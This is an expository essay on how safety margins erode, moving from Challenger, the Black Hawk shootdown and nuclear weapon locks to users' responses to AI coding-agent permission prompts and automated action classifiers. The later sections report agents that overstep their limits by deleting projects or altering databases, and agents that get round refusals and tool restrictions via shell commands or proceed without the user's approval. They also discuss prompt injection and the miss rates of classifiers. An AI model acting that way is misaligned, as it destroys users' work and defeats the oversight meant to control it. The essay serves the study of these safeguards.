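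Rasmussen's main example is the ferry *Herald of Free Enterprise*, which capsized outside Zeebrugge in 1987 after leaving harbour with its bow doors open. He traced the accident to decisions in separate parts of the shipping business. Extra equipment and excess loads had made the ship less stable, and managers had moved it to a harbour with a different berth, where the crew had to change their docking procedure under time pressure. Each decision-maker was trying to save money or time and could not see how the decisions combined. Rasmussen argued that if the final mistake in such a case had not happened, another would probably have caused an accident later.

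Rasmussen's model predicts that defences will decay where cost pressure dominates, and that people will use up any extra safety margin. Evidence against it would be a group of companies that kept their defences intact for years under heavy cost pressure, without a continuing effort to maintain them. A single company would not be enough, because Rasmussen called the migration very likely, not certain. *Modeling Rasmussen's Dynamic Modeling Problem* reports computer simulations that reproduce the migration, which shows that the model is coherent but not that real companies behave this way.

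Rasmussen's preferred remedy was to make the boundary visible and let people practise working near it. He thought working close to a known boundary could be safer than requiring a large margin that would erode unpredictably. His argument supports accepting less protection on paper, but only if people can see where the danger begins.

### Normalisation of deviance

The space shuttle *Challenger* broke apart shortly after launch in January 1986, killing its crew of seven. Hot gas had escaped past the O-rings, rubber seals in a joint of one of the booster rockets. The sociologist Diane Vaughan studied the records and, in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), rejected the conventional account that NASA managers under schedule pressure knowingly overrode engineers who had objected to the launch.

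Vaughan argued that NASA had gradually come to regard evidence of danger as normal. On earlier flights, engineers had found damage to the seals, investigated it and tried to fix it. Columbia Magazine's *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study* explains that because the shuttle kept returning safely, the fixes seemed to work and NASA came to consider the problem an acceptable risk. Each time NASA accepted some damage, the next instance looked less unusual. By the night before the launch, engineers worried about the cold needed data to show that flying was unsafe, and did not have enough to persuade the managers.

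In Times Higher Education's *Risk in the rules*, Vaughan explains that people inside an organisation can come to accept behaviour that outsiders regard as deviant. They may follow every official procedure and still approve something dangerous.

If Vaughan is right, the records should show people openly discussing the warning signs and giving reasons for accepting them. Private notes in which managers called the launch too dangerous before approving it, or signs that they had hidden the damage from reviewers, would count against her and support the older story of deliberate wrongdoing.

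Her explanation does not justify NASA's reasoning. *Challenger* launched in colder weather than any earlier shuttle, so safe returns from warmer launches were poor evidence that the seals would hold. In a new preface to the book, Vaughan (2015) argues that a similar process led to the loss of the shuttle *Columbia* in 2003. That adds a second case, but researchers examined both cases because they had ended in disaster.

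### Practical drift

On 14 April 1994, two US Air Force F-15 fighters shot down two US Army Black Hawk helicopters over northern Iraq, killing all 26 people on board. GAO's *Operation Provide Comfort* (1997) describes several checks that could have prevented the shootdown. The crew of an AWACS, an aircraft that tracks and directs others by radar, knew the helicopters were in the area but did not tell the fighter pilots. The pilots tried to identify the helicopters electronically and failed. They then made one visual pass each, at speeds and distances where they were unlikely to see the markings, and mistook the Black Hawks for Iraqi helicopters.

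In *Friendly Fire* (2000), Scott Snook, an Army officer with a doctorate in organisational behaviour, attributed the accident to practical drift, the slow separation of practice from written procedure. Planners write rules to coordinate a whole operation, but each unit adapts them to its own daily work and assumes that the other units still follow the original version. This does little harm as long as the units rarely depend on one another, but when they suddenly do, their assumptions about each other are wrong.

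In practical drift, each unit may know its own practice well and be mistaken only about what the other units do. This can happen without pressure to cut costs, and without anyone reviewing and approving the change as NASA did with the damaged seals.

Officials who had run the operation gave GAO a different explanation: poor discipline among F-15 pilots. The rules required pilots to report unidentified aircraft to a commander on board the AWACS, who had authority to stop an attack, but the pilots in the shootdown did not. About a week earlier, other F-15 pilots had at first ignored an instruction to break off an interception, and a senior officer had then repeated the rule. There was evidence that the pilots in the shootdown knew about it. An unnoticed drift in procedure cannot easily explain why they ignored a rule that their superiors had just repeated.

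A representative of the accident board, however, told GAO that contacting the commander may not have been common practice, which would be consistent with drift. Poor discipline among fighter pilots also cannot explain why the AWACS crew stayed silent, or why the operation had never properly coordinated Army helicopters with Air Force flights. Snook's account is strongest on these failures between units. The military's many corrections included adding the Black Hawks' flight times to the daily flight orders, which directly addressed the poor coordination.

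Observers could test the theory before an accident by comparing practice with the written rules in several units and asking members of each what they believe the others do. Practical drift predicts that the gap between practice and rules will grow over time and that units will be wrong about what the others do. If the violations came mainly from a few people or squadrons while everyone else followed the rules, poor discipline would be the better explanation.

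### Efficiency and thoroughness

In *The ETTO Principle*, Erik Hollnagel proposed an explanation that does not depend on change over time. ETTO stands for efficiency-thoroughness trade-off. People and organisations have limited time and effort, which they must divide between preparing an activity and carrying it out. They favour thoroughness when safety and quality matter most, and efficiency when output does. They cannot maximise both, and the work fails without a minimum of each.

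Hollnagel also rejects the assumption that failures and successes have different origins. A technician may skip a second reading to finish on time, and do so for years with good results, until the skipped reading would have revealed a fault. An investigator who looks only at the day of the accident will see the shortcut as an error, although it was part of ordinary, successful work on other days.

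The theory therefore predicts that shortcuts will be common in uneventful work too. If researchers sampled ordinary shifts and found that a particular shortcut was five times as common before accidents as on those shifts, they would have good evidence that failures and successes have partly different causes. The general idea of a trade-off is harder to refute, because any choice can be described afterwards as favouring one side or the other. It also doesn't determine how much one side can gain without a loss to the other. Auto GCAS, for example, added protection without taking more of the pilot's time.

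### Telling the four apart

A single accident can fit more than one of these accounts. The differences are easier to see in a simpler case, such as a factory where staff must test a backup valve every month.

| Account | What happens to the valve test | What would count against the account |
|---|---|---|
| Rasmussen | Managers test less often to save money, while other departments weaken other defences | Testing continues for years under cost pressure, with nobody pushing for it |
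| Vaughan | Engineers find small leaks, judge them acceptable and raise the official limit | Engineers privately considered the leaks dangerous |
| Snook | The night shift tests in its own way, while the control room assumes it follows the manual | Each group knows accurately what the other does |
| Hollnagel | A technician does a quick test because production is waiting | Quick tests are much more common before accidents than on other days |

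These differences affect which remedy will work. An outside review of the leak limits might stop the engineers from accepting ever larger leaks, but it would not reveal what the night shift does. Giving the technician more time would help with a rushed test but not with one that managers had cancelled.

### Is drift visible only in hindsight?

After an accident, investigators know which rules mattered and can trace every departure from them. They will nearly always find some, because people practically never follow rules to the letter, as Rasmussen himself observed. Civil servants can even strike by following every rule. So evidence of drift at a company that had an accident doesn't show that drift caused it, unless companies without accidents had drifted less.

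Suppose 1% of companies have a serious accident in a given year, and an investigator would find drift in 90% of those companies and 60% of the others. A company where an inspector finds drift then has about a 1.5% chance of an accident that year, compared with 1% for companies in general. Drift is therefore only weak evidence that a company will have an accident, even though investigators would find it in 90% of the companies that do.

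Some evidence of drift is not open to this objection. The German surveys of machine guards found widespread bypassing, often with a superior's knowledge, in companies that had not been selected because someone had been hurt. It is still uncertain how well drift predicts accidents. To find out, researchers would have to record practices at many organisations in advance, decide which changes they considered dangerous, and then see where accidents happened.

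### Coded locks on nuclear weapons

In the 1960s the US military resisted the permissive action link (PAL), a lock inside a nuclear weapon that keeps it from being armed until someone enters the right code.

Eric Schlosser, in an article republished by Common Dreams (2014), calls the underlying problem an "always/never" dilemma. The weapons must always be available when the president orders their use and must never go off without authority. During a tour of NATO bases in December 1960, members of Congress and a weapons physicist found German pilots sitting in aircraft that were loaded with American bombs and guarded by a single American sentry with a rifle.

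President Kennedy responded with *Permissive Links for Nuclear Weapons in NATO* (White House, 1962), which committed the government to buying locks for all nuclear weapons in NATO commands, whether US or allied forces held them. It did not cover weapons that the Air Force and Navy kept under their own control elsewhere.

In *The secret code is 00000000*, the computer scientist Steven Bellovin (2004) explains that the locks were meant mainly to protect weapons that allies might seize or Soviet troops might capture, not to stop rogue American launch officers. The locks also let the Pentagon station nuclear weapons near the West German border, as it wanted to, with less fear that an advancing enemy or a desperate junior officer would use them.

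Strategic Air Command (SAC), which ran the Air Force's long-range bombers and Minuteman missiles, had less to gain because its missiles stood in silos inside the United States. As Schlosser recounts, the Air Force feared that the code might not arrive in a war, and a top general warned that enemy agents who understood the locks could disable the entire Minuteman force. The Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the armed services, considered military discipline the best safeguard. They relied on a rule that nobody could be alone with a nuclear weapon, and on screening to keep unstable people away. In August 1963, the Department of Defense put off its decision on the missiles until it had considered a feasibility report, according to the archive entry for the department's *Permissive link for Minuteman* (1963).

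The worry about missing codes was reasonable, because a code that never arrives can disable the whole force, while a broken lock disables one missile. If there were a 5% chance of losing the code in an attack, the average loss from a force of 1,000 missiles would be 50, but the actual loss would be either none or all of them. An enemy that hoped to prevent the code from being sent might also be more tempted to strike first.

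The Navy later accepted a lock that crews can force open. According to Schlosser, a Trident submarine crew needs a combination sent by radio to open a safe, which holds the combination to a second safe containing the launch keys. If Washington has been destroyed and no message comes, the crew can cut the safes open with a blowtorch. The safes delay an unauthorised launch without making an authorised one depend entirely on the radio.

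### The code of eight zeros

The Air Force eventually fitted coded switches to the Minuteman launch controls. In *Keeping Presidents in the Nuclear Dark*, Blair (2004), a former launch officer, claimed that it then made them useless by setting the code to eight zeros. Robert McNamara, the defence secretary for much of the 1960s, had told Blair that the missiles had working locks. Bellovin points out that the switches were not strictly PALs, because they controlled the missile and not the warhead, but if Blair was right, the Air Force still bypassed its own safeguard.

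In 2014 the Air Force told Congress that a code of eight zeros had never enabled a Minuteman missile, according to Nextgov's *Pentagon Insists Nuclear Missile Launch Code Was Never '00000000'* (2014). Commonplace Facts (2020) reports that the Air Force also described launching as two separate processes. Crews first have to enable the missile, and then two launch control centres have to command it to fire.

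Blair (2015) answered with passages from Air Force manuals. According to the manual in force in June 1973, the switches on the enabling panel will be set to eight zeros "under normal conditions". The launch checklist had a step for the crew to turn a switch to enable the missile, but none for entering a different code. A checklist from March 1978 added that step. Blair also quoted SAC's official history for 1977, which describes plans to remove the enabling code from the launch control centres and send it to crews with the launch order.

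This is strong evidence that, before the change, crews did not need a code from outside to enable their missiles. It is weaker evidence about the zeros, since "normal conditions" might not include war. Blair replied that he and thousands of other crew members knew the switches stayed at zero during launch, and Schlosser also had more than one source for the claim. Both sides could be right in a narrow sense. The manual mentions a "secure code" that became available when the crew turned the switch, so the zeros on the panel may not have been the code that reached the missile. Either way, the panel did not prevent a crew from enabling its missiles without authority.

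It is also unclear when this arrangement began. The reports that Congress asked about gave its dates as 1962 to 1977, but Schlosser writes that the Air Force added coded switches only in the early 1970s. The 1973 manual is consistent with both accounts.

SAC introduced real codes in 1977 partly to save money. According to Blair, it wanted fewer launch officers, who would have to go on duty more often, so it decided to relax the two-person rule and let one member of each crew sleep during a shift. The SAC history confirms that the new equipment was meant to prevent an unauthorised launch while one of the crew slept.

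Blair adds that crews had been sleeping on duty all along and that the Air Force had knowingly ignored it. If so, the safeguard that the Joint Chiefs had preferred to locks had been weakening for years, and this came to light without an unauthorised launch.

### The explosive in the W88

The US Navy gave up some protection when it chose conventional high explosive for the W88, a warhead for its Trident II submarine missile. A nuclear warhead uses chemical explosive to compress a plutonium core. Conventional high explosive may detonate in a fire or a violent impact, while insensitive high explosive is much harder to set off by accident. An accidental detonation would probably not cause a nuclear explosion, but it could scatter plutonium over a wide area.

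It did so because of weight and range. Insensitive explosive releases roughly two-thirds as much energy per pound, so designers need about one and a half times as much of it. This makes the warhead larger and heavier, so the missile must carry fewer warheads or fly less far. The Navy wanted a missile that could carry eight W88s over a long range, which gives submarines more ocean to hide in. Suppose a missile could carry at most eight warheads to a given target, with no weight to spare. If each became even slightly heavier, the Navy would have to leave one off, although the remaining seven could then each weigh up to 14% more than before.

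The choice also mattered because the warheads sit around the missile's third-stage rocket motor, so an accident with the motor could set off their explosive. The Los Angeles Times (1990) described fears that such an accident could happen while crews loaded missiles at the submarine bases in Washington state and Georgia. Defense Secretary Dick Cheney replied that the W88 was safe when "properly and safely deployed" and met all current standards. His reply did not answer the criticism that a safer explosive was available.

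Later that year a panel of three physicists, chaired by Sidney Drell, reported to Congress. *Nuclear Warhead Safety* (Drell, Foster and Townes, 1990), an extract from their report, noted that the government had already taken one type of missile off its alert bombers because of safety concerns. The full report, the House Armed Services Committee's *Nuclear Weapons Safety* (1990), criticised the government for leaving known safety problems unattended for a decade. According to the summary in *Nuclear weapon safety*, the panel wanted insensitive explosive in all bombs and cruise missiles carried by aircraft. For ballistic missiles such as Trident, the panel recommended a review of whether to keep warheads that lacked it. The panel questioned the Navy's decision but did not call for the immediate replacement of every W88.

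The people most exposed to an accident had no part in the decision. *Notes on Trident Nuclear Weapons Safety* considers a worst-case accident at the Georgia base, in which ten kilograms of plutonium escape as fine particles and the wind blows towards Jacksonville, 55 kilometres away. It estimates that between 5 and 3,300 people would later die of cancer, depending on the weather and other assumptions. A safer design would have meant less range or fewer warheads, and the Navy would have borne all of that loss but only a small part of the harm from an accident.

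That alone does not show that the Navy was wrong. Harvey and Michalowski (1994), in *Nuclear weapons safety*, estimated that making Trident safer would cost several billion dollars and require a small number of nuclear tests. Suppose the worst-case accident had a one in 10,000 chance each year. Even the highest estimate of cancer deaths would then give an average of about ten deaths over 30 years. If the changes cost $3 billion and removed the risk completely, they would cost about $300 million per death prevented. The accident rate is an assumption, and the calculation leaves out evacuation, contaminated land and any chance of a nuclear explosion. It still shows why preventing cancer deaths alone might not justify rebuilding the warheads.

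The case for the Navy's choice had also weakened since it was made. Harvey and Michalowski thought that a safer design would have only a minor effect on operations, especially if arms control reduced the number of warheads on each missile, because a missile with fewer warheads can carry heavier, safer ones. They also argued, in a report described by the Stanford University News Service, that the Trident programme would probably have survived a major accident politically during the Cold War but no longer would.

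Changing how crews handled the weapons was a cheaper option. In *Nuclear Weapons Safety*, the Los Alamos Study Group, a disarmament campaign group, recommended such changes and retiring more weapons as the simplest ways to reduce the remaining risk. The group considered most of the Drell panel's concerns resolved by the mid-1990s, although the W88 stayed in service with its original type of explosive.

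By then the Navy could no longer easily reverse its choice. Changing a warhead's explosive is harder than fitting a better guard to an old machine because it changes how the warhead works, and the United States stopped nuclear testing in 1992. When the government produced the first refurbished W88 in 2021, it replaced the ageing explosive with new conventional explosive.

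## How people respond to permission prompts from AI agents

Many people who run an AI agent on their own files switch off safeguards that take up their time, even though they would suffer most of any resulting harm themselves. The Navy, by contrast, could choose an explosive whose dangers fell largely on its neighbours.

### What a coding agent does and why it asks

A coding agent is an AI agent that writes and tests software. It combines a language model with an ordinary program that can read files, edit them and run shell commands, the typed instructions that control a computer. The model chooses an action, the program carries it out and returns the result, and the model then chooses the next action. A single session can include hundreds of these steps. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) points out that the agent works with the user's privileges, so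 it can delete or send almost anything the user could.

*How we built Claude Code auto mode*, Anthropic's account of its own coding agent, gives four reasons why an agent might do something dangerous. It may overeagerly go beyond what the user wanted, or misjudge what an action will affect. It may follow instructions that an attacker has planted in a file or web page (prompt injection). It may also pursue a goal of its own, though Anthropic had not seen this in practice. The company's incident log includes an agent that misread an instruction and deleted parts of a shared code repository, and another that tried to alter a live database.

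A permission prompt stops the agent before it acts and shows the user the command it is about to run. Like the "prescripts" that Saltzer and Schroeder described, the prompt protects only if the user judges the request.

### The choices and their compliance costs

Users can answer every prompt or choose among several ways of receiving fewer.

| Option | How it works | Compliance cost | Main weakness |
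|---|---|---|---|
| Approve each action | The agent stops before most edits, shell commands and network connections | Frequent interruptions, and the agent waits for every answer | The user may approve without reading |
| Write allow-rules | Commands that match a rule run without a prompt | Time to write the rules and keep them narrow | A broad rule lets almost anything through |
| Use a sandbox | The computer limits which files and websites the agent's commands can reach | Set-up, and failures when legitimate work needs something outside | Files inside the sandbox are still at risk |
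| Bypass prompts | Nearly every action runs at once | None until something goes wrong | Nobody checks the action first |

Permission prompts take up users' time and interrupt the agent's work. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) puts the number of security decisions at dozens or hundreds per developer per day. At ten seconds each, 100 decisions take about 17 minutes. The agent also waits until the user answers, so users can't start a large task and walk away, as Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* acknowledges.

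Allow-rules remove prompts for commands the user trusts. A narrow rule might cover only the command that runs a project's tests. A rule that allows Python covers every Python program, including one that deletes files or sends them over the internet.

A sandbox reduces permission prompts by making many actions safe enough to run without approval. OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, has one setting for what it can access and another for when it must ask permission, such as before leaving the sandbox. Cursor, which makes a code editor with a built-in agent, reports that its agents stop 40% less often in a sandbox than outside one. But Zhong and colleagues found cases of sandboxes blocking tests, software builds and access to graphics processors. Some agents then offer to rerun the failed command outside the sandbox, and repeated offers push users to disable the sandbox altogether.

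Claude Code's option to bypass permission prompts has "dangerously skip permissions" in its name, but it leaves a little protection in place. According to Anthropic's documentation, rules that forbid a particular action still apply, and a few especially destructive commands still bring up a prompt unless the user turns those prompts off too.

Until August 2026, Claude Code asked for permission before most actions unless the user chose otherwise. Anthropic has since made an automated check the default. Most published figures therefore describe people who had to act to avoid prompts.

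### What Claude Code users do

Anthropic's two accounts of Claude Code in 2026 give these figures:

| Measure | Figure |
|---|---|
| Permission prompts approved, early 2026 | 93% |
| Permission prompts approved, August 2026 | 97% |
| Plans rejected | 39% |
| Command-line users with a hand-made allow-rule for shell commands | 49.5% |
| Users who had ever bypassed prompts or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands | 62% |
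| Interactive sessions started with prompts bypassed | 25% |

Nearly all the users who wrote allow-rules wrote broad ones. About 5% of command-line users allowed any shell command, another 43% allowed a whole programming language or something equivalent, and about 1.5% had only narrow rules. The share of users with a rule was growing by about one percentage point a week.

If a quarter of sessions run without prompts, and the danger is the same in every session, prompts can prevent at most 75% of the harm, even if users judge every prompt perfectly. The real limit is probably lower, because an agent that nobody interrupts can do more in a session, and broad allow-rules remove many prompts from the other sessions.

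Permissions can also stay in force after the task that prompted them, just as operators opened machine guards for one job and left them open for production. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem* (Wang, Li and Tian, 2026) calls this scope creep. Each click on "always allow" widens what the agent may do, and the products reviewed in the paper had no systematic way to narrow it.

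### Does a high approval rate mean that users don't read?

A user's approval rate alone doesn't show how carefully they review permission prompts. Suppose 3% of the actions an agent proposes are unacceptable. A perfectly careful user would approve 97% of prompts. A user who rejected 3% of prompts at random would have the same approval rate but would stop only 3% of the unacceptable actions.

The rise from 93% to 97% is equally hard to interpret. The rejection rate fell by more than half, which could mean that users were paying less attention. But Anthropic also released better models during 2026, and the number of users grew quickly. Some of the people who disliked prompts most had presumably bypassed them, so they were no longer counted in the figures.

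Anthropic contrasts users' approval of individual actions with their responses to plans, which Claude Code can write out before it changes anything. Users reject 39% of these plans, so they are clearly willing to refuse the agent. However, plans appear less often than prompts. They also describe a whole approach in ordinary language, and a user may reject one because they want a different design. The comparison therefore cannot show how much of the difference comes from repetition and how much from plans being easier to understand and disagree with.

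Anthropic published the August figures when it announced that it was replacing permission prompts as the default, so it had a reason to emphasise the prompts' weaknesses. The figures on allow-rules and bypassing are harder to dismiss than the approval rate, because they record deliberate choices to receive fewer prompts.

### Experienced users approve more and interrupt more

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026) compared Claude Code users with different amounts of experience. People with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run with full auto-approval in about 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, the share was over 40%. But experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns (stretches of work between the user's messages), compared with 5% for people with around ten sessions.

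Anthropic interprets this as a change in how people supervise. New users approve each action in advance, so they rarely need to interrupt. Experienced users let the agent work, watch what it does and step in when something goes wrong.

The company also mentions other explanations. Experienced users may take on harder tasks, which need more human input. Because prompts were the default, some of the rise in auto-approval may come from people gradually switching to the settings they had wanted all along. The comparison may also reflect the kind of person who becomes an experienced user. It covered people who had signed up after 19 September 2025, so anyone who reached 750 sessions before Anthropic published the results had averaged about five a day. Such heavy users may have been unusually willing to trust the agent from the start.

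Interrupting a larger share of turns doesn't necessarily mean supervising each action more closely. If a turn without prompts contains 20 actions, a user who interrupts 9% of these turns steps in about once every 220 actions, while a user who rejects 3% of prompts steps in about once every 33 prompts.

The reasons for interrupting also suggest that most interruptions have little to do with danger. Anthropic had its model Claude sort 500,000 interruptions by cause. The most common reason, at 32%, was to supply missing technical information or corrections. In 17% of cases the agent was slow, had stalled or was doing too much. Other users had enough help to continue alone, wanted to take the next step themselves or had changed their minds about the task. Some corrections may have prevented harm, but stopping a dangerous action was not among the common reasons.

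### Fatigue, justified trust or better supervision

If fatigue explains why people approve prompts, the same person should miss more dangerous actions after a long run of prompts than at the start, and fewer after a break. To test this, researchers need prompts they know to be dangerous. Anthropic planted dangerous commands in an experiment and found that testers caught fewer of them as sessions went on.

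If users' trust in an agent were justified, they would relax most on the tasks where it made the fewest mistakes, and harm per action would not rise as they did so. Some evidence of justified trust comes from Anthropic's own staff. Between August and December 2025, Claude Code's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled, while the average number of human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3. But Claude judged which tasks had succeeded, and an agent can complete a task and still delete something it should have left alone.

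If watching an agent is a better way to supervise it than approving each action, people who auto-approve should suffer no more harm on similar tasks than people who don't. They would also have to interrupt the agent in time. They can do this when it is slowly pursuing the wrong approach, but a command can delete a folder before anyone finishes reading it.

In a sample of almost a million actions by agents that Anthropic's customers had built, the company estimated that 0.8% were irreversible, which would mean users could in principle reverse the rest after noticing a mistake. Yet among the cases of harm and demonstrated attacks for which Zhong and colleagues knew whether recovery was possible, 40% involved a partial or total loss that nobody could recover. Irreversible actions are rare in ordinary use but account for much of the serious harm, so it makes sense to keep permission prompts for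 them even if users only monitor the agent's other actions.

People may also supervise agents least on tasks where mistakes are hardest to spot. Anthropic estimated that humans were involved in some way in 87% of its customers' agent actions on the simplest tasks, such as editing a line of code, but in 67% on highly complex ones. Possible reasons are that complex tasks have more steps to approve and that experienced users may take on more of them. If complex tasks are also more dangerous, the average rate of involvement overstates how well human oversight protects against harm.

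### What developers say they do

For *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), Salerno, Gao and colleagues interviewed 18 software practitioners between June and August 2026 and then surveyed 115, of whom 107 answered the questions about permissions.

Of those 107, 47.7% said they read requests carefully, 33.6% said they skimmed them, and 20.6% said they approved by default. Some gave more than one answer. A third said they had become less careful over time. One interviewee complained that clicking something every ten seconds defeated the point of being faster. Another, with three hours to deliver a piece of work, read nothing and only tested the result.

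Many people said they focused on requests that seemed risky. In the survey, 76.6% said they checked requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges more carefully, and 63.6% said the same of unexpected requests. Almost all were more willing to give an agent read-only access to files. Of the respondents, 61.7% would never give an agent access to sensitive data, and 56.1% would never give it full administrator rights.

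A high approval rate could come from developers sorting prompts by risk, rather than from fatigue or blind trust. A developer who recognises 95 out of 100 requests as routine at a glance can spend most of their review time on the other five. This is like the nurse who can tell immediately that a sensor has come loose. It works as long as dangerous requests look different from routine ones.

Users are probably less careful than their answers suggest, as the Washington construction workers were with hearing protection. Salerno and colleagues had no logs to compare with the answers, and they recruited volunteers through professional contacts and social media, which may have attracted people with strong views on permissions. Still, respondents had little reason to exaggerate their carelessness, so the true share who had become less careful is more likely to be above the third who admitted it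 than below.

Salerno and colleagues also warn against treating repeated approvals as preferences. A developer who approves the same command 20 times may trust it, or may be in a hurry. If the developer was in a hurry, software that learned from those clicks would permanently allow a command that nobody had considered carefully.

### When reading the prompt doesn't help

Zhong and colleagues collected 290 public reports of agents misusing files, published between February 2024 and March 2026 and covering 13 products. Of these, 158 described confirmed harm by the agent, 49 demonstrated an attack, and 83 described a weakness without demonstrated harm. The researchers found that human review contributed to 105 of the 290. In 80 reports the user let actions run without approval, and in 31 the prompt did not give the user enough information to judge. A few reports involved both.

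One Cursor user turned off deletion protection so that the agent could clean up duplicate files. The agent later deleted 90% of the project.

The reports show how harm can happen, but they can't be used to estimate how likely it is. They cover many products, they include weaknesses that had harmed nobody, and people who post about a lost project don't always mention their settings. Auto-approval was involved in 28% of the reports, close to the 25% of Claude Code sessions that start in bypass, but this similarity doesn't show that bypassing is no more dangerous than answering prompts.

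More attention would not solve the problem with the 31 uninformative prompts. A prompt usually shows the text of a command, not what the command will do. For example, "python3 setup.py" looks like a routine installation, but it runs whatever code is in that file. A command to build a program may also run a malicious component that someone has slipped into the project and that copies the user's passwords. Even a careful developer would probably approve both commands.

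Refusing a request may not stop the agent either. In 77 of the reports, an agent could use shell commands to get around restrictions on its other tools, for example to display a file that another tool was barred from reading. One of Salerno and colleagues' interviewees refused several requests from Codex, which then stopped asking and carried on another way. The interviewee could not tell whether it was still respecting the refusals. Users often want the agent to find another way, such as finishing a task without a password. But a user who refuses a single command may have meant to rule out the whole approach, and the prompt offered no way to say so.

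Zhong and colleagues built a file system called YoloFS to solve some of these problems. It holds an agent's changes in a separate area until the user accepts them, and prompts the user in advance only for sensitive access, such as reading a private key. The user makes fewer decisions and can review what the agent actually did to the files. In 112 routine tasks, agents using YoloFS succeeded as often as agents with existing safeguards and interrupted the user less. In 11 tasks with hidden harmful side effects, the agents noticed and reversed the damage in eight, and the user could still reject the changes in the other three. YoloFS can't unsend an email or undo a change to a remote database.

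### Other products and proposals

Wang and colleagues reviewed 59 papers, 21 agent products and 26 security add-ons as of April 2026. Fifteen of the 21 products asked for approval while the agent was working, 16 let users limit what it could access, and 14 let them write rules. The researchers concluded that no existing method combined a low burden with strong protection.

They also argued that people had to stay involved, partly because none of the products used a second AI model to check whether an action matched the user's intentions. That reason soon weakened, because Anthropic had already released a preview of such a check in March, and it became Claude Code's default in August. Their other point still holds: users know things about their own intentions that they leave out of their instructions and that no model can reliably guess.

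Michael and Roesner tested five commercial agents from Anthropic and OpenAI in May and June 2026 for *How Agents Ask for Permission* (2026). The agents tended to either ask constantly or let an AI model decide, with little explanation or control. ChatGPT asked about every action that a permission setting covered, and the researchers found no way to approve actions in advance. When ChatGPT controlled a remote browser in its agent mode, they found no way to set permissions. The Claude chatbot sometimes approved an action itself, such as drafting an email, even though the user had selected "Needs approval". Users of such a product may believe they are reviewing actions when they are not.

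The reviewers also examined 21 proposed permission systems, most of them from academic papers. Only six clearly let users change or withdraw a permission later. Without that option, a user who grants access in a hurry may be unable to correct the mistake.

Other companies describe the same pressures as Anthropic but publish less about how users respond. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) reports that Codex users previously had to choose between frequent approvals and a "Full Access" mode without oversight. With OpenAI's automated reviewer, sessions stop for a human about 200 times less often than under manual approval. Cursor says that users inspect approvals less carefully as they accumulate, especially when running several agents at once.

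Approval and bypass rates for Codex and Cursor are hard to find and would be difficult to compare with Claude Code's. According to Zhong and colleagues, Codex and Cursor let the agent edit project files without asking, while Claude Code asks in its manual mode. A product that doesn't ask permission for the most routine actions should have a lower approval rate, even if its users read prompts no more carefully.

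## Automated checks in place of human approval

An AI model can answer permission prompts in the user's place, as in Claude Code's auto mode, which Anthropic released as a preview in March 2026. The model doesn't get tired of prompts, but it sometimes allows an action that a careful person would have refused. Anthropic called auto mode a substantial improvement for people who had been bypassing prompts but "arguably a regression" for people who reviewed every action carefully.

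### Which actions the check reviews

In auto mode, Claude Code sorts each action before the agent can carry it out:

1. Actions that can't change anything, such as reading or searching files, generally run at once. So do actions that match a narrow allow-rule.
2. Edits to files in the project folder also run at once, because users can review them later in version control, which keeps earlier versions of the files.
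3. Nearly everything else goes to a classifier, a second AI model that allows or blocks the action. This includes most shell commands, requests to websites and changes to files elsewhere.

Auto mode also suspends broad allow-rules, such as permission to run any Python program. The many users who had written such rules therefore get additional checks as well as fewer prompts when they switch to auto mode.

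The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's proposed actions, but not the agent's explanations or the contents of the files and web pages it has read. The agent therefore can't argue for an action, and an attacker's planted instructions don't reach the classifier directly. Anthropic also tried a version that received only the actions. It missed the fewest dangerous actions but blocked things users had plainly asked for, so Anthropic chose a version that missed more of them.

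### Two stages

The classifier first makes a quick yes-or-no decision, with instructions to block if in doubt. If it would allow the action, the action runs. If it would block the action, the model considers the case again, this time reasoning step by step, and makes the final decision. The second stage can only release actions that the first would have blocked, so it reduces false alarms but adds misses. Anthropic measured both effects:

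| Test | First stage alone | Both stages |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless actions blocked, in 10,000 real actions from Anthropic staff's sessions | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| Misses among 52 real actions that overreached, or went beyond what the user had authorised | 6.6% | 17% |
| Misses among 1,000 artificial attempts to leak data | 1.8% | 5.7% |

If one action in 1,000 is dangerous, 10,000 actions would include ten dangerous ones. The first stage alone would stop about nine of them, along with about 850 harmless actions, so only 1% of its blocks would be correct. Both stages together would stop about eight dangerous actions and 40 harmless ones, so 17% of blocks would be correct. Anthropic chose to use both stages, which in this example means missing roughly one more dangerous action to avoid about 800 false alarms.

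The 17% miss rate is uncertain because it comes from only about nine misses among 52 actions. The true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 30%. Anthropic took the actions from sessions in which an employee had refused the action or someone had flagged it afterwards, so the sample leaves out overreach that nobody noticed. Such overreach may also be harder for the classifier to recognise. Anthropic has replaced the model behind the classifier since March, so the current error rates may differ.

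In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had correctly identified the action as dangerous but wrongly classed it as one the user had agreed to. A user who asks an agent to tidy up a project, for example, has not agreed to every deletion. Anthropic tried rewording the classifier's instructions but found no solution whose benefits outweighed its drawbacks.

### Why a block doesn't stop the agent

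When the classifier blocks an action, the agent receives the reason and an instruction to look for a safer way and not to work around the block. After a false alarm, the agent usually makes one more attempt without interrupting the user. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user.

Because of that limit, false alarms can still bring prompts back. A session would reach 20 blocks after about 235 harmless actions at a false-alarm rate of 8.5%, or about 5,000 at 0.4%. The first stage alone would have stopped more dangerous actions, but it would have interrupted people during long tasks, which auto mode was meant to avoid.

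Claude Code blocks an action if the classifier fails to return a decision, according to Anthropic's documentation. An unnecessary block usually only slows the agent down. Auto GCAS, by contrast, does nothing when it lacks reliable data, because an unnecessary pull-up could endanger a pilot.

OpenAI's automated reviewer for Codex also lets the agent continue after a block. Trębacz and colleagues illustrate this with 10,000 actions from OpenAI's internal use. Of these, 9,280 stayed inside the sandbox and needed no review. Under manual approval, each of the other 720 would have prompted the user. The reviewer allowed 713 of them and refused seven. After four of the refusals the agent found a safer way to continue, and after the other three it stopped to ask the user.

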